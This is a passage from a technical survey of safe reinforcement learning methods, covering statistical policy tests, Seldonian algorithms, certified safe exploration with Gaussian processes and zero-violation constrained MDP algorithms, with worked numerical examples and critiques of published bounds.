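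With little data, the search tends to pick candidates that do very well on the training set and then fail. To reduce this overfitting, the authors mix the candidate with the initial policy and choose the mixing proportion by cross-validation. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the strict test never accepted a new policy with 50 runs. It accepted improvements with 900 runs, or 400 with mixing.

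Thomas and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using each accepted policy to collect more data. With the bootstrap, 50 runs could be enough for a first improvement. At an allowed error of 5%, they saw no wrongly accepted policies on a small grid or on a marketing task built from a large company's data, and fewer than 0.6% on Mountain Car. They reused old test runs in later tests, although those runs had already influenced which candidates the search would propose. The strict guarantee does not cover this reuse, but they expected its effect to be small, and the low error rates are consistent with that.

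### The Seldonian design

Thomas, Castro da Silva, Barto and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this procedure into a general design. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user writes down a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where g ≤ 0 means acceptable, and chooses a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

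1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate solution.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The search in the second step can use any method, however unreliable, because the guarantee comes entirely from the third step. A poor search only makes "no solution found" more common. The design is not specific to reinforcement learning. The 2019 paper also applied it to predicting students' grades, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

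The paper's reinforcement learning experiment concerned insulin, which people with type 1 diabetes inject before meals, many using a calculator to work out the dose. Seldonian ML's tutorial *Example: Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* explains that a physician often adjusts the calculator to the patient, and that a learning algorithm could do this from data. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar too high, while too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. An algorithm that maximises a single reward might improve blood sugar on average but cause more hypoglycemia.

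Thomas explained in a UMass Amherst announcement of the paper that a user can tell a Seldonian algorithm to improve an insulin pump's controller without making hypoglycemia more frequent. In the paper's experiments, the Seldonian algorithms prevented dangerous behaviour that standard algorithms caused. The insulin experiment used a simulator, so it does not show how much data the method would need from real patients.

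This rule compares the new settings with the old ones, so if the old settings cause hypoglycemia once a week, new settings that do the same are acceptable. A patient who needs an absolute limit requires a different g, and the old settings may not meet that limit.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Importance weights become unreliable when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, deal with this by limiting the difference in advance. They start from a base policy that is already fairly safe and count its violations over many runs, which gives an upper bound ε_base on its violation probability. They then require the new policy to satisfy

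π_new(a | s) ≤ α · π_base(a | s)

for every state and action, where α ≥ 1 is the maximum policy ratio. Each factor in a run's importance weight is then at most α. A run with T decisions is at most α^T times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy, and adding up all the unsafe runs gives

ε_new ≤ α^T · ε_base.

The designer can compute this bound before the new policy's first flight, or even before training begins. The environment has to stay the same, but nobody needs to know how it works.

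The bound grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With ε_base = 0.9% and 21 decisions, α = 1.12 raises the bound to about 10%. With 100 decisions, the same α would multiply ε_base by more than 80,000, so the designer would have to lower α to about 1.024 to keep the bound at 10%. At that ratio, the new policy can hardly differ from the base policy.

To enforce the ratio, Cloete and colleagues replace the new policy at every step with the closest policy that satisfies it. They use only this corrected policy to choose actions, including during training. Their policies draw each action from a bell curve, and the corrected policy's curve must be narrower than the base policy's. The base policy therefore has to be quite random to leave room for improvement.

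They tested the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. To keep T low, they made the robot act a tenth as often as usual and cut the time limit from 100 decisions to 21, since the base policy needed about 14 on average. About 10,000 runs gave ε_base = 0.9% with a failure probability of one in ten million.

The theoretical bound reached 100% at about α = 1.25, while upper bounds computed from 1,000 test runs of each new policy stayed near 2.5% over the same range. That figure probably overstates the risk, because the bound for the base policy was also about 2.5% with 1,000 runs but fell to 0.9% with 10,000. At α = 1.12, where the theoretical bound is 10%, the robot reached the goal only 2.1% faster. At α = 100, the policy trained with the correction was 14.3% faster and its bound from test runs was still about 2.5%, but the theoretical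 bound was no longer useful. A second policy, trained without regard to the hazard and corrected only afterwards, was 19.3% faster at α = 100 but had many more violations.

SPoRt gives a guarantee during training, but only from the base policy onwards. Cloete and colleagues trained the base policy with an ordinary algorithm, which has no such guarantee.

### Why repeated tests need stricter limits

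Training can produce hundreds of policies, and if each test has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error grows quickly. Suppose a tester runs new flights for each of 100 candidates, all of which crash slightly too often. The chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. This is the worst case, because the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate is close to 5% only when its crash rate is just above the limit. If all 100 crashed on 2% of their flights, the chance that at least one would pass the 299-flight test for a 1% limit would be about 21%.

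The simplest remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual error probabilities. It holds even if the tests are not independent. To keep the total error probability for 100 tests to at most 5%, the tester allows 0.05% for each, which raises the number of flights per test from 299 to 757. This increase is manageable because the number of flights grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the error probability allowed for each test.

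If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the tester can make each test stricter than the last. A common schedule gives test k the error probability

δ_k = 6δ / (π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ even for an unlimited number of tests. With δ = 5% and a crash limit of 1%, the first test takes 348 flights, the tenth 806 and the hundredth 1,265.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Two years later, Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*. He added that the slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − δ)^k remained unproven for the method, because its rounds share training data and so are not independent.

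With the union bound, all accepted policies meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't cover the rejected candidates, which also fly when they are tested directly. To cover every policy that flies, the tester has to combine the union bound with tests on old data, so that no candidate flies before it has passed. SPoRt needs no union bound, because the guarantees for all its policies follow from a single test of the base policy. Other methods build one confidence set that stays valid throughout training.

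### Certificates from sampled runs in 2026

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to construct barrier certificates, because a count of violations does not show where a policy is safe. A barrier certificate assigns a score to each state, and the states with scores of zero or more form a region that the policy should rarely leave. This region is a probabilistic counterpart of an invariant.

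They first train a policy for 100,000 episodes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then sample 1,000 runs. The policy takes images as input, so a neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the barrier's score is a linear function of that list. They fit a strict barrier and a generous one, which give a lower and an upper bound on the violation probability with δ = 0.1%.

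Next, they look for states between the two barriers, whose safety is uncertain, and continue training from starting states that lead there. This reduced the upper bound from 41% to 18% for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 48% to 15% for CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Further training with ordinary PPO left the upper bound at 45% for Ant and 43% for CartPole. Even an upper bound of 15% is far too high for most uses.

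Prashant and Easwaran use the same runs to fit the barriers and to certify them, without a separate test set. The theory allows this, but the bound weakens with each adjustable parameter. Their formula for the bounds seems too optimistic, however. With one parameter and no violations, it gives a bound of zero for any number of runs, whereas the theorem they derive it from gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs. The true bounds may therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones.

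The certificate applies to the policy at the time of sampling. Training has no guarantee, and its second phase deliberately leads the agent towards states that may be unsafe.

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) combine sampling with the reachable sets that verifiers use. They train a neural network to predict the next state and use it to predict whole runs. They compare these predictions with 1,000 real runs of the policy, called calibration runs, to measure how far off the predictions can be.

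The error margin comes from conformal prediction. Suppose each run has a single error score, such as its largest prediction error. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. The 901st smallest calibration score is therefore at least as large as the new run's score with probability at least 90%. This argument needs no assumption about the dynamics or the quality of the network, although a poor network leads to wide margins.

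Adding the margin to each predicted state gives a set for each step, which the verifier checks like any other reachable set. Ma and colleagues repeat the check for 2,000 new starting states. If a fraction f of them pass, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

(f − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where N = 2,000, δ = 5%, and α = 10% is the allowed chance that a run leaves its predicted sets. Even if every starting state passes, this comes to only 83%. A direct count would be much tighter, because 1,000 calibration runs without a violation would already rule out a violation probability above 0.3% at the same δ. The sets are more useful in training, where they let the designer penalise policies that might come close to danger.

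The theorem also assumes that the margin works 90% of the time for every starting state, but conformal prediction ensures this only on average over starting states. This matters little when nearly all starting states pass, because a union bound then gives almost the same result.

In CartPole, Ma and colleagues certified their policy as safe with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five methods they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two drone tasks, some rival policies also had strong guarantees over long periods, but only because the drones had learned to stay almost in place.

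As with the barrier certificates, the guarantee covers one fixed policy. The method collects its first data with random actions and then gathers new runs with each intermediate policy. The training penalty makes violations less likely, but no theorem bounds how many occur. A new policy visits different states, so the old error margins don't apply to it, and certifying it takes a new set of real runs.

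## Exploring only from states already known to be safe

A statistical test checks one policy, so each new policy needs a new test. An agent can avoid this repeated testing by learning which states are safe. Any policy that never leaves a set of safe states is itself safe, so the agent can use one reliable list of safe states to keep every policy safe during training.

Suppose a rover explores a map of square cells. Each cell s has a safety value g(s), which might be higher on gentler slopes, and the cell is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The rover doesn't know g, but it gets a noisy measurement of g(s) when it visits s. It knows where each action leads, and it starts in a seed set, a few cells that an engineer has vouched for. It must never enter an unsafe cell. Problems with expected-cost budgets or unknown dynamics need other methods.

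### One event that covers all of training

After t measurements, the agent has an estimate μ_t(s) of each cell's safety value and an error margin m_t(s). The safety proof needs margins that satisfy

P( |g(s) − μ_t(s)| ≤ m_t(s) for all s and all t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are too weak for this, because the chance of an error grows with the number of cells and measurements, as it does with repeated tests. The agent also uses earlier results to choose where to measure next, which the textbook formula doesn't allow for.

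*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* uses a union bound to cover all the cells at once, giving each cell an equal share of δ for each of two unknown functions, safety and reward. With 1,600 cells and δ = 5%, each of the 3,200 shares is about 0.0016%. Splitting δ this way widens the margins only slightly, because they depend on the share only through the square root of a logarithm.

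Dividing δ, the allowed chance of error, into equal shares can't cover an unlimited number of time steps, so the proofs use a gambling argument. A gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. If the noise averages zero, betting on its direction is no better than a fair game. The proofs set up the bets so that the gambler's fortune passes £1/δ whenever the noise pushes an estimate outside its margin. The chance of this ever happening is therefore at most δ, even if the agent measures forever and chooses each cell based on all the earlier results.

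### Gaussian processes and the multiplier β

Most of these methods get their estimates from Gaussian process regression, which predicts an unknown function at places nobody has measured. The user chooses a kernel k(s, s′), a number that expresses how closely the values at s and s′ are related. A typical kernel equals 1 when s = s′ and falls towards 0 with distance. For each cell, the method returns a mean μ(s), which is its best estimate, and an uncertainty σ(s):

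μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(s)

Here y is the list of measurements, K contains the kernel values between measured cells, k(s) contains those between s and the measured cells, and λ allows for noise.

Suppose λ = 1 and the rover has made one measurement, which gave 3. In the measured cell, μ = 1.5 and σ is about 0.71. In a nearby cell with kernel value 0.5, μ = 0.75 and σ is about 0.94. Far away, μ = 0 and σ = 1, as if the rover had measured nothing. If it measured the first cell 99 times and got 3 on average, μ there would rise to 2.97 and σ would fall to 0.1.

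The error margin is σ(s) times a multiplier β. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, |μ(s) − g(s)| ≤ β·σ(s) for every s and at every time, if

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper bound on the norm of g, which is larger when g varies more sharply relative to the kernel. R describes the size of the noise. Extreme noise values must be no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The information gain γ is the most that this number of measurements could reveal about g, wherever the agent takes them. For a common smooth kernel in d dimensions, γ grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1).

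The term B covers the error that smoothing would cause even without noise, and the rest covers the noise. Although Gaussian process regression models g as random, this theorem applies to any fixed g with a norm of at most B.

For example, with B = 2, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, β is 2.53. Lowering δ to 0.05% raises β only to 2.61, while doubling B raises it to 4.53. A cautiously high guess for B can therefore increase β much more than a stricter confidence level does. Guessing too low is worse, since it can lead to significant safety violations, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025).

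Earlier work used a much larger multiplier, √(2B² + 300γ·ln³(t/δ)). With the same numbers and t = 100, it exceeds 1,100. The σ it multiplies is up to ten times smaller in this example, but the margins are still more than 40 times as wide. Such margins would certify almost nothing, which is probably why implementations typically choose β by rule of thumb. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler et al., 2024) points out that choosing β this way invalidates the guarantee.

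### How the safe set grows

The agent also needs a limit L on how quickly safety can change, so that g(s) and g(s′) never differ by more than L times the distance between s and s′. Write l(s′) for the lower bound μ(s′) − βσ(s′), or the highest such bound so far if an earlier one was better. The agent certifies a new cell s if some cell s′ that it may already visit satisfies

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

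Suppose cells are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on in a row, with L = 1 and h = 0, and only cell 0 is known to be safe. The rover measures cell 0 until the lower bound on its value is 2.5. Cell 1 must then have a value of at least 1.5, and cell 2 at least 0.5, so the rover certifies both. Cell 3 could be as low as −0.5, so the rover can't certify it yet. The rover drives to cell 2, where new measurements raise the lower bound to 1.2. Cell 3 must now be at least 0.2, so the rover certifies it, but cell 4 could still be as low as −0.8.

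The proof that the rover never enters an unsafe cell works by induction. Assume that all the error margins hold, which has probability at least 1 − δ. The seed cells are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every cell certified so far is safe and that the agent certifies a new cell s because of s′. Since the margins hold, g(s′) ≥ l(s′), and the limit L then gives

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

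So s is safe too. The rover only enters certified cells, and therefore every cell it visits in the whole of training is safe.

This proof uses probability only in the assumption about the margins, so the failure probability remains δ however often the set expands. But if the margins don't hold, the guarantee fails for the whole run, and the rover could enter several unsafe cells.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced this approach in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses among decisions, such as settings for a medical device, rather than movements, so it can try any decision certified as safe at any time. In each round, it considers certified decisions that might be the best and those where a good result would certify new ones, then tries the one with the widest error margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every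 decision it tries is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it finds one nearly as good as the best it could have certified.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on synthetic data, movie recommendations, and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord for patients with spinal injuries. Films that the user strongly disliked counted as unsafe, as did painful stimulation settings. A standard optimisation algorithm with no safety threshold made unsafe choices in their experiments.

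### Getting there and back

A rover has to cross the cells in between to reach a distant one, and it can get stuck in a safe cell. Suppose the rover can roll down a ledge from cell 2 to cell 3 but can't climb back up, and cell 4 is unsafe. Cell 3 is safe, but a rover that enters it can't leave safely.

The return rule in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* guards against such traps. It has to hold even if someone recalls the agent at a random time, and Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works under the agent's present uncertainty. For example, suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is through one door on the first map and another door on the second. Both maps have a way home, but the agent doesn't know which door to take.

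Moldovan and Abbeel proved, by reduction from 3-SAT, that deciding whether any policy obeys this rule is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore imposes a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It replaces all possible environments with their average and subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. It then finds the best return policy, and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. In their grid maps, the penalty was twice as large as necessary, so the algorithm sometimes rejected safe moves.

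A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps, on a grid of 20-metre cells. Without the safety rule, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of the height map by 3,214 units of entropy. When the rover had to keep a 0.98 probability of being able to get back, the reduction was 7,680, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. The rule helped exploration here because a stuck rover learns nothing more. Planning took about six seconds per step at the 0.98 level and under two seconds without the rule. The algorithm checks the probability separately at each step, so it doesn't guarantee that level of safety over the whole run.

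Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the return requirement with SafeOpt's expansion rule. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, the rover may visit a new cell only if it meets three conditions:

1. The expansion rule certifies it as safe.
2. The rover can reach it in one step from a cell it may already visit.
3. From there, the rover can get back to those cells by passing only through certified ones.

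The ledge example fails the third condition, so the rover stays out of cell 3. The second condition makes the set grow one step at a time. When the lower bound in cell 0 is 2.5, the rule certifies cells 1 and 2 together, but the rover may visit cell 1 after the first update and cell 2 only after the second.

If the seed cells are connected to one another, the rover can always travel between any two cells it may visit without leaving certified cells. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cell on the rover's path is safe and the rover eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy ε. Their bound on the number of measurements at least quadruples when ε is halved.

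One test of SafeMDP used a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with cells one metre wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a stricter limit of 25°. The rover started on flat ground between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, and it never attempted an unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the slope limit, it drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that moved at random. A version that measured the most uncertain cells, whether or not they could expand the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

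The experiment didn't use the settings the theorem requires. Turchetta and colleagues fixed their β at 2, which in their notation multiplies σ by √2, or about 1.4. They also certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to decide where to measure. They chose these settings to make each iteration safe individually, because requiring joint safety over the whole run would have made the rover too cautious. The experiment is good evidence that the return condition matters, but it doesn't test the joint guarantee.

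### A cheaper way to estimate safety

The standard Gaussian process computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP, the algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keeps SafeMDP's expansion and return conditions but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements.

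For each cell, the algorithm stores running totals of the weights, their squares and the weighted measurements. A new measurement changes only the totals of cells within a fixed distance w, so an update takes the same time after ten thousand measurements as after ten. If all nearby measurements have equal weight, n of them give the error margin

m = Lw + (R/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln(2N√(1 + n)/δ)),

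where N is the number of cells. The second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first never does, because a measurement taken a distance w away can differ from the cell's own value by Lw. With the settings in the paper's test on a 20 by 20 grid (L = 0.08, w = 1, R = 0.04 and δ = 5%), the margin is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never go below 0.08.

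Once the margins are small enough, the agent stops exploring and maximises reward within the certified cells. If it explores until every margin is at most 0.1, the theorem limits the loss in total reward to 0.2/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 20 out of a possible 100, so "near-optimal" is a loose description at these settings.

The paper compares CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses Gaussian processes and also explores before maximising reward. On the synthetic grid, neither method entered an unsafe cell, and their best rewards were similar. As the number of iterations rose from 50 to 300, CoLSafe-MDP's running time hardly changed, while SNO-MDP's grew steeply.

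The other test used a 40 by 40 grid from a map of Mars, with unsafe slopes in a sixth of the cells:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Time for exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for maximising reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Certified cells, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

Exploration was almost 14 times as fast, and the whole run about 2.4 times as fast. A difference of one violation is too small to show which method is safer, and SNO-MDP ran with a fixed β of 4.1. The paper claims that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe cells, but its figure of 1,979 can't be right for the 40 by 40 grid it describes, which has only 1,600 cells. The speed comparison doesn't depend on this count.

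The Mars test kept L = 0.08 from the synthetic grid, and the paper doesn't report whether the real terrain is that smooth. No violations occurred, but the proof doesn't apply if the terrain is rougher.

CoLSafe-MDP saves computing time, but it needs more measurements because it expands its safe set more cautiously. This suits a rover that has a weak processor but can take measurements easily. If each measurement requires a long drive or wears out the machine, a Gaussian process is probably the better choice.

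### What expansion cannot reach

Some safe cells remain out of reach however long the agent explores. Suppose cell 5 is unsafe, while cells 6 to 10 are safe and have high rewards. To certify cell 6 from cell 4, two cells away, the agent would need a lower bound of at least 2 in cell 4. Cell 5 would then have a value of at least 1 and would be safe, which contradicts the assumption. The expansion rule therefore can't jump over an unsafe cell.

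Sui and colleagues note that, even without noise, any algorithm that relies on the limit L can certify only what it can reach from the seed set through a chain of safe decisions. They therefore compare SafeOpt with the best decision it could have certified, which may be much worse than the best decision overall. SafeMDP can reach even less, because the rover also needs a route to each state and back.

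The agent also misses some safe cells at the edge of the region it can reach. If cell 3 has a true value of 0.9 and L = 1, the agent can't certify cell 4 however often it measures cell 3, even if cell 4 has a safe value of 0.5. With cells half as wide, a value of 0.5 in one cell would be enough to certify the next, so the agent misses less of the safe region on a finer grid.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) examine how large a safe region can become when the dynamics are uncertain, in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. Like Anderson and colleagues, they model the environment with sets of possible next states. The agent can collect data only inside its safe region, and the region can grow only if those data rule out dangerous possibilities outside it. They prove that this growth requires some continuity assumption, because otherwise data from inside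 the region give no information about states outside it.

The method alternates between finding the largest safe region under the current model and using data from that region to improve the model. The region never shrinks, the model's uncertainty never grows, and the process ends when the region and the model can no longer improve each other. Finding the best possible model is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm approximates it. On classic control tasks, it expanded the safe region without a violation and converged within a few iterations.

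At that point, more exploration won't help. A rover can explore the far side of an unsafe strip only if someone supplies safe cells there and a route to them that avoids the strip.

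## Keeping expected cost within budget in every episode

The rover could measure the safety of each cell and avoid any it had not certified. An expected-cost budget applies to a whole policy, so the agent can't check it one state at a time. Suppose a helicopter is allowed to land hard on at most 10% of its flights. A hard landing costs 1, any other landing costs 0, and the budget is d = 0.10. The agent can change its policy between flights, but every policy it uses must have an expected cost of at most 0.10.

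### Three ways to count violations

Let π_k be the policy in episode k, and K the number of episodes. The cumulative violation is

max{0, Σ_k (J_c(π_k) − d)}.

In this sum, episodes below the budget offset episodes above it. The violation without cancellation counts only the excesses:

Σ_k max{0, J_c(π_k) − d}.

The strictest requirement is zero violation, J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k.

Suppose the agent alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 0.20 and one that never lands hard. The first is 0.1 over budget and the second 0.1 under, so the cumulative violation after 1,000 flights is zero. But on 500 of those flights, the helicopter had a 20% chance of a hard landing. If flights under budget don't offset those over it, the total violation is 50. As Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, avoiding a collision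 does not repair an earlier crash.

Real algorithms do alternate like this. Many maximise reward minus a weighted cost, raising the weight when the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under, so the policy can swing back and forth. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard algorithm of this kind on a small random task in which safety and reward conflicted. The algorithm kept exceeding the budget throughout the run, although its average violation shrank. With extra terms that dampen the swings, it settled on a good safe policy.

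Even without cancellation, the total doesn't show how far individual episodes went over budget. A total of 1 could come from ten flights that were each 0.1 over budget, or from a thousand that were each 0.001 over.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts the cost above the limit at each step, so a step below the limit can't make up for one above it. Its algorithm limits the total excess but still allows violations while it explores. A limit on every step can also be too strict. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a moment but must not drain its battery.

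### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Most algorithms with zero violation use some version of the following procedure before each episode:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from past episodes.
2. Add a confidence radius to every estimated cost, including an allowance for errors in the transition probabilities.
3. Add a bonus to every estimated reward, with larger bonuses for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
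4. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most d, run the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The second step keeps the agent safe. If the true values lie within the radii, a policy's true cost is no higher than its pessimistic cost, which is within budget. The third step makes the agent explore, because actions with little data get a larger bonus. If such an action turns out badly, the new data shrink its bonus and the agent becomes less likely to choose it.

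Suppose the agent has an estimated cost of 0.06 for a new helicopter policy, based on n flights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives the radius

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 1% and n = 500, the radius is 0.073. The pessimistic cost is then 0.133, so the agent rejects the policy even though its estimated cost is well within budget. With 5,000 flights, the radius is 0.023 and the pessimistic cost is 0.083, so the agent admits the policy. It would need 1,656 flights to bring the pessimistic cost down to 0.10.

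A full algorithm needs slightly wider radii that hold at all times, as the rover did. It also can't test every policy, because a task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has about 10^120 of them, not counting those that choose at random. Instead, the agent records what happened after each action in each state at each step, and uses these records to estimate the cost of any policy. It can then find the best admissible policy with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The number of variables in the program is proportional to the number of states times actions times steps, which is 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 for this task.

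### Starting from a safe policy

Before the first flight, the radii are so wide that no policy passes. The agent therefore needs a known safe policy π_0, such as a very slow descent, and that policy's expected cost. Suppose this cost is 0.02.

The agent can then try an unknown policy occasionally. Before each flight, it tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to use the unknown policy or π_0 for the whole flight. The unknown policy could have a cost of 1. If the agent chooses it with probability w, the expected cost of the flight is at most

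(1 − w) · 0.02 + w · 1,

which is within budget if w ≤ 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. Stradi and colleagues use this rule in their algorithm S-OPS, and update the probability as data arrive. After 500 flights with the unknown policy, its cost bound has fallen from 1 to 0.133 in the example above. The agent can now choose it on up to 71% of flights, although it still can't use it on every flight.

The guarantee averages over the coin toss. If the unknown policy always lands hard, it causes about 8 hard landings in every 100 flights, and π_0 causes about 2. Together these equal the 10% that the budget allows, even though every flight that uses the unknown policy ends in a hard landing.

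The speed of learning depends on the gap between the budget and the safe policy's cost, Δ = d − J_c(π_0), which is 0.08 here. If the safe policy had a cost of 0.09, Δ would be 0.01 and the agent could at first use the unknown policy on only 1.1% of flights. At that rate, collecting 500 flights with the unknown policy would take about 45,500 flights in total, compared with about 6,100 at the 8% rate. If Δ were zero, the agent could never try a policy that might exceed the budget.

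### The zero-violation theorems

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that their algorithm OptPess-LP satisfies

P( J_c(π_k) ≤ d for all k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the joint form of the guarantee. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret is at most of order H³√(S³AK)/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with K. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, an unchanging environment, and a known safe policy with a known cost below d. The paper also shows how to proceed when the agent doesn't know this cost.

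Regret proportional to √K/Δ means an average loss per episode proportional to 1/(Δ√K). This average approaches zero as K grows, but under this bound an agent with half the gap Δ needs four times as many episodes to reach the same average loss.

OptPess-LP runs only the safe policy π_0, with no coin toss, until π_0's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. This can take a very long time, because the algorithm multiplies each confidence radius by 1 + HS to allow for errors in the transition probabilities. For example, in the task with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with a budget of 2, δ of 1%, and a π_0 that has a cost of 1 and always follows the same path, OptPess-LP would use only π_0 for about the first 600 million episodes of a billion-episode training run.

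In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) saw this problem when they implemented OptPess-LP. It chose the safe policy for long stretches, and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Their algorithm, DOPE, has a smaller penalty for transition errors, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S. It is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, which further encourages exploration. In their simulations, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier algorithms.

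Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a minor error in DOPE's proof. The proof needs a penalty that never increases, but DOPE's can increase as data arrive. A slightly larger penalty that never increases would repair the proof. Their algorithm, DOPE+, lowers the regret bound by another factor of √H. The total cost of an episode is at most H, so its variance is at most H². DOPE's analysis in effect allows for a variance of H² at each of the H steps, or H³ in total, and DOPE+ avoids this overestimate. If Δ is proportional to H, the DOPE+ bound is only a factor of √S above the least regret that any algorithm can guarantee, even without a budget.

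These rates describe very long training runs. DOPE+'s penalty includes a term of 10,000·H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. In the 20-state task, this term alone exceeds 1, the highest possible cost of a step, until the agent has tried an action hundreds of billions of times in the same state and at the same step. The theorem shows how regret grows with the size of the task, but it doesn't give a practical way to set the penalty.

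AlwaysSafe, an algorithm from 2021, relies on other prior knowledge. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes a setting in which the agent starts with a small abstract model that covers only the aspects of the task relevant to safety. The agent uses this model to stay within budget while it learns the rest, and gradually moves from a cautious policy to one that maximises reward. In Simão's experiments, the agent stayed safe even when safety and reward conflicted. However, AlwaysSafe has no regret bound, and Bura and colleagues describe its performance as variable.

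All these methods treat each state separately, which is impractical for tasks with many states. Kitamura and colleagues describe states and actions by p numbers, called features, and assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities depend linearly on them. Their algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, keeps expected cost within a single budget in every episode, and its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. Earlier algorithms for this setting with comparable regret either broke the budget, took exponential time, or could only enforce a limit at each step rather than over the whole episode.

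OPSE-LCMDP runs the safe policy only when the agent's uncertainty about that policy's cost exceeds half the gap Δ. Otherwise, the data already show that the safe policy is within budget with room to spare, so at least one policy passes the pessimistic test. Kitamura and colleagues first analyse this rule in a one-step version of the problem, where the safe policy runs at most on the order of p²·(ln(K/δ))²/Δ² times. With δ = 1%, going from a million episodes to a billion raises this bound less than twofold.

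| Algorithm | What the agent knows in advance | Regret, leading term |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | H³√(S³AK)/Δ |
| AlwaysSafe | An abstract model of safety | No bound proved |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | H³S√(AK)/Δ |
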